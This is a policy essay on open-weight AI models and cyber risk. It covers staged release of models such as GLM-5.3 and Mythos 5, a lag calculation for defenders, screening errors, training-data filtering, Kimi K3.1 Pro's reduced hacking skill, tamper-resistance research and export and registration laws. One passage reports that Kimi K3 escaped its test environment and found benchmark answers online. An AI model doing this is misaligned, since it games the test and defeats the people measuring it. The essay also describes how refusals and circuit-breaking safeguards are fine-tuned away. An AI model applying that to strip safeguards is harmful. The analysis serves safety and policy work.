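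Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of fixes. Maintainers normally get 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and most of that time remained. Some had probably made fixes without announcing them. Others were overwhelmed, and a few had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. The first reason was fair in May but stops applying once the 90 days are over. The third will remain a problem after any disclosure deadline, because a head start in finding flaws doesn't give volunteers more time to fix them.

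Companies can make repairs faster when the code is their own. Anthropic says customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a less capable model on general sale, to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Glasswing therefore probably helped firms with paid engineers more than it helped the small open-source projects those firms rely on.

Anthropic later added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. SecureWorld's *Alert* puts the eventual total at roughly 200 and notes that Claude Fable 5, a related model, went on public sale on 9 June. Baptista and Chen explain that Mythos 5 is Fable 5 without the cybersecurity safeguards, and that only vetted organisations can use it.

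Eighteen days before Fable 5 went on sale, Anthropic wrote that no company, including itself, had strong enough safeguards for models of this kind. It may have been close to finishing such safeguards, but it both set the condition for release and judged when it had met that condition.

### GLM-5.3's two weeks

Z.ai went through the later steps much faster. It announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and immediately let subscribers use the model in its own coding tools. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* reports that Z.ai initially limited the most sensitive cybersecurity functions to selected partners and verified users. Z.ai published the weights in late August.

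According to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), a researcher at Concordia AI said that, as far as they knew, Z.ai was the first Chinese laboratory to publicly justify delaying weights on safety grounds. Concordia had written a risk framework with Z.ai, so it wasn't a neutral observer, but the precedent is useful because other Chinese developers can no longer say that nobody in their position delays weights for safety reasons.

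The delay was less impressive. Z.ai said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Only the trained refusals come with the weights, and Fasano and colleagues easily got past them. Z.ai had also announced the release date before finishing its safety checks. Bad results could still have made it postpone, but it had a reason not to find any because it had promised customers a date.

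Z.ai gave some security partners early access to GLM-5.3, so they had two weeks to prepare before it became available to everyone, including criminals. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary arrangement with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register for their most capable hacking models and have set no date for lifting the requirement.

GLM-5.3 also came with a new licence. Earlier GLM models used the MIT licence, a standard permissive one, as does the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#24)*, quote a clause in the main model's licence that covers companies selling access to models. Any such company whose revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, exceeds $10 billion in any 12 months must pass a Z.ai security review before using GLM-5.3 commercially. Z.ai decides what the review covers. The clause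 might improve security at a few very large hosts, but they already have security teams, and it does not apply to small hosts with no monitoring.

### What a delay buys

Suppose open models trail closed ones by L months, and defenders need d months to write a fix for a flaw and get the fix installed. If defenders find the flaw on the day the closed model becomes available to them, they finish L − d months before attackers can download an equivalent open model. AISI put the lag in hacking ability at four to seven months.

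Defenders won't find every flaw on the first day, however. If they find flaws at a steady rate throughout the lag, they will fix those from the first L − d months in time and miss the rest. The share they fix in time is (L − d)/L, or zero when d is longer than L. The table gives the margin in months, with this share in brackets:

| Time defenders need (d) | L = 4 | L = 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 months: two weeks to write a fix, installed at once | 3.5 (88%) | 6.5 (93%) |
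| 2 months: two weeks to write it, 45 days to install it | 2 (50%) | 5 (71%) |
| 3 months: 90 days in all | 1 (25%) | 4 (57%) |
| 4.5 months: 90 days to write it, 45 days to install it | −0.5 (0%) | 2.5 (36%) |
| 12 months | −8 (0%) | −5 (0%) |

Anthropic says maintainers take two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview. The software industry usually waits 90 days after a flaw is discovered, or about 45 days after a fix is released, before publishing the details. Nobody knows whether users install fixes within 45 days, and many of the organisations that used Log4j did not.

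A delay is still useful when the margin is negative. If L is 4 and d is 4.5, a flaw found on the first day stays exposed for two weeks. If attackers had received the model on the same day as defenders, the flaw would have stayed exposed for four and a half months.

Z.ai's two-week hold can be treated as adding half a month to L. If L is 4 and d is 2, the hold would raise the share of flaws fixed in time from 50% to 56%. That is a modest gain for a short wait, and it assumes that defenders spend the extra two weeks working with a comparable model.

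The calculation probably makes defenders look better off than they are, because d depends on how many flaws they find. The two-week average may also count only the flaws that maintainers had already patched, leaving out the slowest fixes. If maintainers fixed the 75 most serious flaws in about six weeks, or 50 a month, the other 455 would take another nine months at that pace. Anthropic had 827 more waiting to be reported. Maintainers have probably sped up since May, but a model that finds flaws ten times faster can easily lengthen the queue.

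A fixed value for L is also too simple. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that in July, Kimi K3 failed to run code of its choice using any of the 41 browser flaws in ExploitBench, while the strongest closed models, with their safeguards off, succeeded on an average of 20. GLM-5.3 succeeded on seven in the Japanese test. Much of the lag in one dangerous skill therefore disappeared in a single summer, even though Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2, which came out in June.

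The margin also leaves out the benefits lost by waiting. A hospital that could have used the model in April gets it in August. For biological weapons, d might be the years it takes to develop and distribute a vaccine. A lag of four to seven months covers little of that time, so the model would have to stay closed until some other defence existed.

### Leaks, copying and rivals

A developer can lose control of the timetable. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its language model LLaMA only to researchers whose applications it approved. About a week later someone posted a link to them on 4chan. Meta had some copies removed from websites, but the weights remained public.

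The risk of a leak rises quickly with the number of people who hold the weights. If each has a 1% chance of leaking them, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak is 10% with ten holders and 63% with a hundred. Glasswing avoids this problem because its partners use Mythos on computers they don't control. A partner might let an outsider use its account, but Anthropic can close it. Thieves could still steal the weights from the developer, and would then have the strongest version without waiting for any release stage.

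Hosted access does not prevent distillation, in which rivals train their own models on the hosted model's answers. In March 2023 a Stanford team paid OpenAI less than $500 to produce 52,000 examples of instructions and replies using a model whose weights OpenAI kept private. The team then spent less than $100 training the smallest LLaMA model on them. The resulting model, Alpaca, followed simple instructions about as well as the OpenAI model in a small comparison.

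Developers can limit how much each customer can query a model and look for accounts collecting answers in bulk, though a determined rival can open more accounts. Giving a model only to selected partners makes collection harder, which is another reason to make partner access the second step, before general hosted access.

Distillation doesn't always produce an inferior copy. *Chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled* mentions an allegation that Z.ai's GLM-5.1 was distilled from Claude Opus 4.6. Whether or not it was, GLM-5.1 did better than Opus 4.6 in a test of ten scenarios based on flaws the testers had previously found, including one at a major American bank. Ten scenarios are too few to rank two models, but the result counts against assuming that distilled models are reliably inferior.

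Preventing distillation wouldn't preserve the lag indefinitely, because rivals also improve their models through their own work. According to KrASIA, Z.ai attributes GLM-5.3's gains to more training on long, realistic programming tasks. If that is right, the model's hacking ability grew partly as a by-product of making it better at programming, which every developer will keep doing.

A pause can also fail because a competitor publishes first. If another company had released an equally capable model five days into Z.ai's hold, the remaining nine days would have protected nobody. The most capable open-weight developer can therefore delay the public's access by no more than its lead over the next most capable one. A longer delay requires several developers to wait together, or a government to make them wait.

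### Defenders who fail the vetting

Vetting also fails when it is slow or refuses the wrong people. *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*, a letter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes how Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol both refused to help a team check the security of the OpenWorker software. Hugging Face had the same problem earlier, while investigating its break-in.

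Screening will inevitably reject some honest applicants, and when attackers are rare, those applicants can outnumber the criminals it stops. Suppose 10,000 people apply to use a hacking model and 100 of them are criminals. A screening process that judges 90% of each group correctly would reject 90 criminals and admit ten. It would also reject 990 honest applicants, or 11 for every criminal it stopped. That may be a good trade if one criminal could damage thousands of computers, but some of the 990 would have used the model to fix security flaws.

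Screening errors also affect some applicants more than others. SecureWorld's list of Glasswing members includes Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, which are easy to identify and have security departments to vouch for their staff. A volunteer who maintains a compression library under a pseudonym has neither advantage, and after the XZ Utils attack an AI developer would have good reason to be suspicious. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program lets approved professionals use its public models without certain safeguards, and the company supports work to help maintainers handle reports. These measures help, but the volunteer still needs a company's approval.

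With open weights, nobody needs approval to use the model. As a compromise, the developer can run the model for maintainers, as Z.ai has offered to do. Maintainers then get most of the benefit without passing a test designed for companies.

### Tiers and substitutes

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) propose a tiered scheme in *Beyond the Binary*, written for the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank. How openly a developer may release a model would depend on a rigorous assessment of its risks, and riskier models would need more evidence of safety. They complain that one company can now freely publish, with minimal evaluation, a model that another would consider too dangerous. They also want to separate advanced models from the rest. Some of the ten most downloaded text models on Hugging Face were about 400 times larger than others, and a single rule for all ten would make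 little sense.

Özcan and colleagues divide the work among three groups. Developers and their investors build the models, safety institutes and other experts assess them and set thresholds, and governments and public institutions enforce the rules and prepare society for the models that are released. One company would no longer make all four decisions, provided that the assessors can delay a release. This system is weak when it is voluntary. Özcan and colleagues point out that Meta published the weights of its most advanced models without any public assessment against its own safety framework.

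Seger and colleagues start from the purposes of openness. They ask what people want from published weights and whether something less risky could provide it:

- Researchers and auditors who want to examine a model could get access designed for that work.
- Developers who want faster progress could join secure collaborations.
- People who don't want a few companies to control AI could have more say in how those companies develop and govern it.

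They also recommend staged release and standards for publishing individual components, such as code or data. They think governments should enforce safety measures when the stakes are high enough.

The two proposals fit together fairly well. The tiers determine when to withhold weights, and the alternatives reduce what people lose in the meantime. But the alternatives don't make up for every loss. A researcher with special access still needs the developer's permission, and a vote on how a company should behave doesn't help a British hospital whose American supplier has cut it off. A committee choosing a tier should therefore weigh these losses as well as the danger of releasing the weights.

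Both proposals also depend on how much evidence is enough to publish a model. A speech recogniser could qualify quickly. For a model that is good at hacking, Özcan and colleagues want credible evidence that its risks can be effectively mitigated. The model's refusals wouldn't provide that evidence, because users can remove them, so most of it would have to concern defences outside the model. Seger and colleagues expect that some models will become safe to publish as society grows more resilient. A regulator could, for example, allow release once maintainers had fixed 90% of the serious flaws the model could find in the most widely used software. The release date would then depend on how quickly volunteers fixed them, so a developer who wanted to release sooner would have a reason to pay for the repairs.

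## Safeguards built in before weights are released

If a model stayed harmless however people modified it, its developer could publish the weights immediately without giving up protection. Many small or narrow models meet this standard without special effort. It is harder to meet for a model good enough at biology or programming to help an attacker. The developer of such a model can train it to refuse dangerous requests or try to keep it from learning the dangerous material.

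Users can easily remove a model's refusals because developers add them late in training. By then the model has already learned about viruses from its training text, and fine-tuning it to decline certain questions doesn't erase that knowledge. If the developer removes the dangerous text before training begins, an attacker has little to recover and must instead teach the model the subject, which takes suitable documents as well as computing power.

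### Leaving dangerous biology out of the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this idea by training several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights and 550 billion tokens of training text. One was trained on the unfiltered text and the others on filtered versions.

The filter had two stages. A program first searched every document for blocklisted terms, such as "pathogen". About 92% of the documents contained too few of these terms to need a closer look. A small AI model could then identify the hazardous documents among the remaining 8%. For the main phase of training, O'Brien and colleagues deleted every document the blocklist had flagged, as a precaution. They used the second stage only for one version of the shorter final phase, where it reduced the share of deleted documents from 9.4% to 5%. The filtering took less than 1%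 of the computing power needed for training.

O'Brien and colleagues tested what the models had learned with multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original questions, compared with 25% for random guessing among four options, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also added a harder test in which the model never saw the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder test, but they matched the unfiltered model on unrelated knowledge and common sense.

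Filtering can still make a model less useful to some users. The blocklist removed many harmless documents about biology, and their absence might matter to a virology laboratory even if it wouldn't to a law firm.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of the relevant biology. The models remained substantially resistant throughout the 10,000 training steps (each step adjusts the weights once), whereas earlier protections had failed within several hundred. Ordinary fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles did not restore the knowledge, but it quickly undid "circuit breaking", a method that scrambles a finished model's internal processing of dangerous topics. A company that fine-tunes a model for its own purposes could therefore accidentally remove some safeguards.

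Ten thousand steps is a modest obstacle, since the attack took about 17 hours on two specialised chips and would cost under $150 at an assumed rental price of $4 per chip per hour. O'Brien and colleagues are more hopeful that attackers will struggle to get the documents. The research dataset and accompanying tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble. That would stop most lone attackers, but not a state or anyone who could download somebody else's retrained copy.

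Filtering fails to protect a model when someone supplies the missing information at the time of use. O'Brien and colleagues gave filtered models 1,000 questions based on biology papers, each with the summary of the relevant paper, and the models answered well. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and gave it the documents.

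O'Brien and colleagues argue that a model adds little when the documents are easy to find, because a person could read them directly. This is convincing for a single fact but less so for a long project, where the model might help by combining dozens of papers. But a model with no knowledge of a subject may be bad at searching for information about it, as human novices are. Casper and colleagues knew of no test of this on large models.

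Filtering also works better for facts than for attitudes. When other researchers removed abusive text from training data, their models were sometimes easier to push into bad behaviour than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model needs precise information to explain a laboratory technique but very little to be rude. Filtering would probably not have prevented GPT-4chan, since Kilcher supplied the racist messages himself.

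Nobody knows how well these results carry over to the largest models. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 400 times as many weights as the models in *Deep Ignorance*, and a larger model may learn a subject from the few documents a filter misses. Casper and colleagues report that one attempt at filtering was ineffective on OpenAI's gpt-oss.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 Moonshot AI tried to remove hacking ability from a leading open-weight model and published the results. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more post-training, the later stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success.

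Moonshot found that the model became steadily better at exploiting software flaws as this training increased, although nobody had set out to teach it hacking. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company traced the improvement to security material in the model's general training data and to security tasks among the practice exercises. It removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

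It then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the program's source code, the runnable file and a short hint, and had three attempts to run code of its choice despite the program's usual protections. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
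| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |

Without the removal, the extra training would have added 57 percentage points to Kimi K3's score. The removal reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. It also doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but an attacker could make up much of that difference by trying again. If every task were equally hard and every attempt independent, the released model would need five attempts to do better than the unfiltered version did in three. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so it might need more.

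The small effect makes sense because hacking overlaps so much with programming. To fix a crash, a programmer reads unfamiliar code, works out which input causes it and tries one idea after another. Someone writing an exploit does the same work and then goes further. A filter can find facts about a particular virus because they appear in a fairly small set of specialised papers, but a model learns to trace faults through a program from millions of ordinary programming examples. If a developer removed those examples, few people would want the model.

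Moonshot's result is only a partial test of filtering, because the company started from Kimi K3, which could already solve a third of the tasks, and filtered only the data it used afterwards. A developer that filtered from the beginning, as O'Brien and colleagues did, might achieve more, but it would have to pay for a complete new training run to find out.

Outside testers soon found that the model was still good at hacking. On 8 December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that it was the first open-weight model to match Mythos 5 on AISI's new simulated networks. Anthropic gives Mythos 5 only to vetted organisations. Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, adds that Kimi completed the whole attack on a small company network in three of ten attempts, at about $42 per success. Mythos 5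 succeeded in two of ten, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both models failed on the hardest network, and none of the networks had human defenders.

Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of AISI's tasks, so the testers had no safeguards to remove. The older Kimi K3's safeguards also did not stop it from attempting exploits, according to NIST, the American standards agency that houses CAISI.

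Moonshot defends releasing K3.1 Pro by comparing it with closed models. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) quotes the company's aim "not to release open weights that would extend the absolute frontier" of hacking ability, and Moonshot says the model trails closed models that had been public for at least three months. This standard does little to protect potential victims, because a criminal may gain a great deal from a slightly weaker model whose use nobody monitors.

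DeepSeek V4.1-Flash's score is a better argument for the release, because it suggests that people could already download a model at least as good at writing exploits. AISI's results don't necessarily contradict that, since an attacker on a company network needs many skills besides writing exploits.

### Training that resists tampering

A developer can train a model to be harder to tamper with later, instead of removing data. In one approach, the developer simulates an attack by fine-tuning a copy of the model on harmful material, sees how quickly the dangerous ability returns, and adjusts the original so that the next attempt takes longer. Other methods disrupt the internal calculations the model uses for a dangerous subject, or delete some of the weights involved.

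Researchers who design these methods often report that they withstand thousands or even tens of thousands of examples of hostile fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues found that the best methods lasted only several hundred steps when other people attacked them. One step can cover several examples, so the gap is smaller than it looks, but designers seem too optimistic about their own defences. The results in *Deep Ignorance* call for some of the same caution, because the designers of its defence also ran the attacks, and they acknowledge that a different attack might work better.

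Methods that last longer tend to make the model less fluent and less knowledgeable in general. Most also train the model against only a narrow range of attacks, and a model that resists one kind can fail against another. Casper and colleagues think these methods could be improved, for example by starting the training earlier or using more varied attacks. They also say that enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, so the realistic aim is to make undoing it take a lot of resources.

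Even that aim is hard to meet. Casper and colleagues estimate that thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Developers also have little commercial reason to try, because outsiders would get much of the benefit.

### Sixteen open problems

Casper and colleagues, several of whom work at AISI, list 16 unsolved technical problems in five areas:

| Area | Open problems |
|---|---|
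| Choosing training data | Which dangers does filtering reduce? Can filters cope with many languages, images and huge datasets? Can a model work out dangerous things from harmless text? |
| Resisting tampering | How can developers remove knowledge so that it stays removed? Can they plant false beliefs without side effects? Can a model resist using dangerous documents that someone gives it? |
| Testing modified models | What should a standard test contain? Which modifications reveal the worst case? Which attacks and defences are worth trying? How can anyone test thousands of models? |
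| Staged access | If a developer withholds part of a model, can attackers rebuild it? Can split models be fast and cheap? Can special hardware or encryption control use? |
| Tracing models | Can a hidden mark survive modification? Can investigators tell which model another came from? Can a developer prove how it trained a model? |

Some of these problems look much harder than others. O'Brien and colleagues trained models on deliberately wrong biology to plant false beliefs, but the models' scores on the dangerous subject often went up. Splitting a model between the user's computer and the developer's is slow because the two must exchange data for each piece of output. If the part the developer keeps is small, attackers can easily rebuild it. Current methods for running a model in encrypted form handle tens of millions of weights, so Kimi K3.1 Pro is tens of thousands of times too large.

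Progress on the last problem in the table would let Moonshot prove that it had filtered certain data out of training, so a regulator would not have to take its word. For a large model, the calculations still require far too much computing power.

Few developers report much work on these safeguards. Casper and colleagues read the documentation for ten of the most popular open-weight language models of 2025. The developers of six models mentioned choosing training data for safety, some in only a sentence or two. None mentioned tamper-resistant training, and only OpenAI, for gpt-oss, reported testing a version that it had deliberately made more dangerous. Developers may do more than they report, but outsiders can't rely on safeguards they don't know about.

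### Testing a model that people will modify

OpenAI's test of gpt-oss is a good starting point because it used a version modified for misuse. Other testers should likewise decide what kind of attacker worries them and how much that attacker could spend, then build the most dangerous model they can within that budget.

Suppose that a developer wants to publish a model that is good at biology in general but has had dangerous virology filtered out. A useful test would go roughly as follows:

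1. Before seeing any results, the developer and an outside body agree on what the modified model must be unable to do.
2. Outside testers remove its refusals, fine-tune it on the missing subject, and give it a search tool and relevant papers. They try these attacks separately and together, because *Deep Ignorance* found that a combination can beat defences that survive each one alone.
3. They record how much ability returns for each amount of money, computing time and data. "Resists fine-tuning" means little without a price.
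4. They modify the best open models already available in the same way and compare the results.
5. If the modified model does well on written tests, they run an uplift trial with people.

Testers also need to run enough attempts. At the usual 95% confidence level, a model that fails all ten attempts could still have a success rate of up to 26%. If it fails all 100, the limit falls to about 3%. The test environment has to be secure too, because a score is useless as a measure of skill if the model can look up the answers. Constantin notes that Kimi K3 escaped from its test environment in August and found the answers to a benchmark online.

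The clearest case for release would be a modified model that stays well below the agreed danger level even after testers have used their whole budget. The margin matters because the tools for improving a model will keep changing after its weights are fixed at release, so a model that only just passes in December might fail by the following summer.

A model above the danger level could still qualify if it added almost nothing to what people could already do with existing open models modified in the same way. A regulator would also have to track how much these small additions add up to over time. A model that met neither condition could stay closed for the time being.

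Kimi K3.1 Pro is an example of why the comparison has to use modified models. Moonshot reported that the released version scored 81%, but an attacker with security data could try to train the missing skill back in. The unfiltered version's score of 90.5% is a rough guide to what that attacker might recover, so it is the safer figure for deciding whether to release the model. It is higher than DeepSeek V4.1-Flash's 85.7%, but attackers could improve DeepSeek's model too, so Moonshot's figures can't show how much its release added to what attackers could already do.

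## Laws and state controls on open weights

Moonshot chose its own standard for publishing Kimi K3.1 Pro. A government could instead impose a standard or forbid publication. In *Where the Weight Lies*, Meyers (2026) asks what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether a state could implement it.

A state can impose duties on developers before they publish a model's weights, make websites remove the weights, regulate the companies that supply computing power, or punish people who misuse the model. Only a rule that applies before publication can keep the weights out of circulation altogether, so most of the legal debate concerns that stage.

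### Before publication: the European Union

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, covers "general-purpose" models, which can do a wide range of tasks. It exempts developers from some duties if they publish a model's weights and information about its architecture and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share the model. They don't have to publish the training data, so DeepSeek R1 can count as open source under the Act while failing the Open Source Initiative's definition.

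| Duty | Closed model | Open-source model | Model with systemic risk, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| A representative in the EU, for foreign developers | Yes | No | Yes |
| A policy for obeying copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A public summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
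| Risk testing, risk reduction, incident reports and security | No | No | Yes |

The European Commission, which enforces these duties, says in its guidelines that a model doesn't qualify for the exemption if its licence restricts use by very large companies. Llama doesn't qualify for this reason, and GLM-5.3 probably doesn't either.

Under the EU AI Act, a model has systemic risk if its abilities are advanced enough to cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes this when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common estimate is 6 × N × D, where N is the number of weights the model uses for each token and D is the number of tokens in its training data. The largest version of Llama 3.1 has 405 billion weights and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10²⁵, nearly four times the threshold. DeepSeek R1's base model has 671 billion weights but uses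 only 37 billion of them for each token. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives 3.3 × 10²⁴, about a third of the threshold, though R1 was among the strongest open models of its day.

Computing power is a convenient measure because a developer knows it before training ends, but it misses efficient models and small specialised ones. The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk, and the developer of a model above it can argue that the model doesn't pose one.

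These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Anthropic could obey a recall order by switching off a hosted model, but Moonshot, which publishes its models' weights, could only take down its own download page.

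The AI Act affects open weights mostly before release, when a developer still has to test the model and reduce its risks but doesn't need EU approval to release it. The Act places few duties on people who modify the model later. Under the guidelines, someone who fine-tunes a model takes on a developer's duties only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original, and removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that. This rule spares people who make smaller changes a lot of paperwork, but the Act then relies on the original developer to anticipate what others will do with the model.

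### Before publication: the United States

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, advised the government not to restrict open weights yet. It recommended that the government collect and evaluate evidence of their risks, and be ready to restrict some models if the risks grew.

In January 2025 the Biden administration put export controls on the weights of the most powerful closed models but excluded published weights. In May the Trump administration abandoned the rule. Its AI Action Plan, published that July, supported open models, left developers to decide whether to publish their models, and proposed making it easier for start-ups and academics to get computing power.

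In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the strongest models up to 30 days before release. For an open-weight model, this period would be the government's last chance to act before an irreversible release. But developers could decline to take part, and most of the leading open-weight developers are Chinese.

The Commerce Department used much stronger powers that month. On 12 June, it told Anthropic that the company needed a licence to give any foreigner access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5, even inside the United States, according to *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026). Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. It could do this only because it still held the weights. The government lifted the controls within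 weeks. An October analysis on Lawfare describes the overall result as a licensing system in practice, although the executive order disclaims any licensing requirement.

American export law generally leaves alone information that anyone can get freely, so using it to control open weights would mean stopping their publication. According to Just Security, a website about law and national security, export controls would force developers to check who their users are, which would end open access while doing little about misuse at home. A publication ban might also fail in court. In 2000, a federal appeals court ruled in an encryption case that the US constitution's free speech protection covers source code. A court might see weights differently, since people can't read them, but a developer would have good reason to sue.

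Governments can reject a ban on open models and still impose duties on developers. Tech Policy Press calls banning open models "a terrible idea" but would require developers of both open and closed models to reduce foreseeable risks to an acceptable level. CAISI already does much of the monitoring that NTIA recommended, and its results for GLM-5.3 show that the evidence has changed since 2024. A duty to act on such results would fit NTIA's advice better than a ban or another round of monitoring.

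### Before publication: China

In July 2026 Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that "we must … encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) warns against reading this as unconditional support for open weights. In the same speech, Xi called for "security and controllability" and for better measures against loss of control.

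Webster thinks the government could stop Chinese companies from publishing weights whenever it wanted, so officials must have found the risks of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 acceptable. Open releases help Chinese companies attract users, investors and staff, and undercut expensive American models. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will lead the government to stop these releases, because online identity checks and surveillance already make it hard to organise in secret. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests are more likely to change its position.

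In July, Reuters reported that Chinese authorities had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones (AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, 2026). FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026) compares the idea to the American controls on Anthropic.

The proposal that followed was much milder towards open weights. On 16 October, China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM) and science ministry published a draft that would add 23 AI technologies to the country's list of banned and restricted exports. Restricted technologies can be exported only with a licence. Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) reported that the draft restricts models with more than 2 trillion parameters. Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 2.8 trillion, exceeds that limit. But the draft excludes models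 that are already public, and future open releases would qualify for automatic licences.

In *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), a question-and-answer statement about the draft, China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM) says exporters with an automatic licence could go ahead almost as soon as they file. Selling access to a hosted model would need no licence, but installing a restricted model on a foreign customer's own computers would need an ordinary licence. If the final rules match the draft, it might therefore be easier for a Chinese company to publish its weights than to sell a private copy to a foreign hospital. Biden's export rule had a similar gap, since it controlled private transfers of weights but not their publication.

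The draft is stricter about certain data and uses. Yuyuan Tantian's *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), from an account affiliated with the state broadcaster, explains that it would ban exports of models trained on what China classes as "core data" and restrict those trained on "important data", whatever their size. It would also ban exports of AI technology for generating and mutating malicious code, and restrict technology that helps find software vulnerabilities. The draft's effect depends heavily on whether officials apply these categories to general models that happen to be good at hacking. If they put a future GLM model in the malicious-code category, it would be banned from export and so ineligible for the automatic licence.

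Public comments closed on 15 November, but one part of the system took effect immediately. Until the final list comes into force, MOFCOM's official announcement, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), requires companies to register before exporting any listed technology. Companies decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list. The form has fields for the recipient, destination, purpose and expected value, which don't suit a file that anyone in the world can download.

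Yuyuan Tantian reported on 23 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and completed open-source releases and overseas licensing. *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) notes that neither company immediately replied to requests for comment. If the report is right, registration hasn't stopped open releases so far. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) argues that Beijing is showing it can cut off the supply of open models but is not doing so now. Registration gives officials the advance notice they would need to block a release.

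### Model registries

In 2023, Gillian Hadfield, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly proposed a national registry for large AI models in the United States. Developers would tell the government what they had built, and officials could consult the record when something went wrong. China's registration system and the EU's requirement that developers notify the Commission of models with systemic risk both resemble such a registry.

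A registry costs a developer much less than a licensing system, and it can support stronger rules later. For open weights, it could include a fingerprint of each file, a short code computed from the file's contents. A hosting site could then check whether an upload matched a registered model. But changing a single weight completely changes an ordinary fingerprint, so the check would miss every fine-tuned version. Better methods for tracing one model to another would help, but Casper and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem.

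A registry also includes only what developers choose to report or what officials discover. It would be most reliable for large companies, whose training runs are hard to hide, and least reliable for people who privately turn a published model into a hacking tool.

### At the hosting site

After a developer publishes weights, a government can order hosting sites to remove them. Under EU law, a hosting site can already be liable for illegal content that it knows about and leaves up. In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 requires platforms to remove sexual images published without consent, including deepfakes, within 48 hours of a valid request. The act doesn't cover the models that generate these images, so a model could stay online after a fake picture it produced was removed. British legislation introduced in 2025 goes further for child abuse images, making it a crime to possess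 or supply an AI tool made to generate them.

Taking a model off a website mainly stops casual users, as it did with GPT-4chan and Civitai's celebrity models. Even Kimi K3.1 Pro, at 2.8 terabytes, would take only about six hours to download over a gigabit connection, and people can share copies without a website.

Sites that wait for a complaint before checking a model usually act too late, because people have already copied it. They could instead hold the most capable new models for a day or two and check them before making them public. Developers could avoid this check by publishing on their own websites, but they would lose some of the audience they reach through Hugging Face.

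### At the computing provider

Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of published models, but only if they target the right chokepoints. For the largest models, the companies that own the chips are an obvious chokepoint, since most users depend on those companies.

Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that firms providing access to models are often in the best position to deal with misuse. A law could require every company that runs a sufficiently capable model to check and monitor its customers, whoever developed it. Lawfare describes another proposal, which would make companies liable for hosting Chinese models. This is a poor way to prevent misuse, because it would cover a harmless Alibaba speech recogniser but not an American model as dangerous as Kimi.

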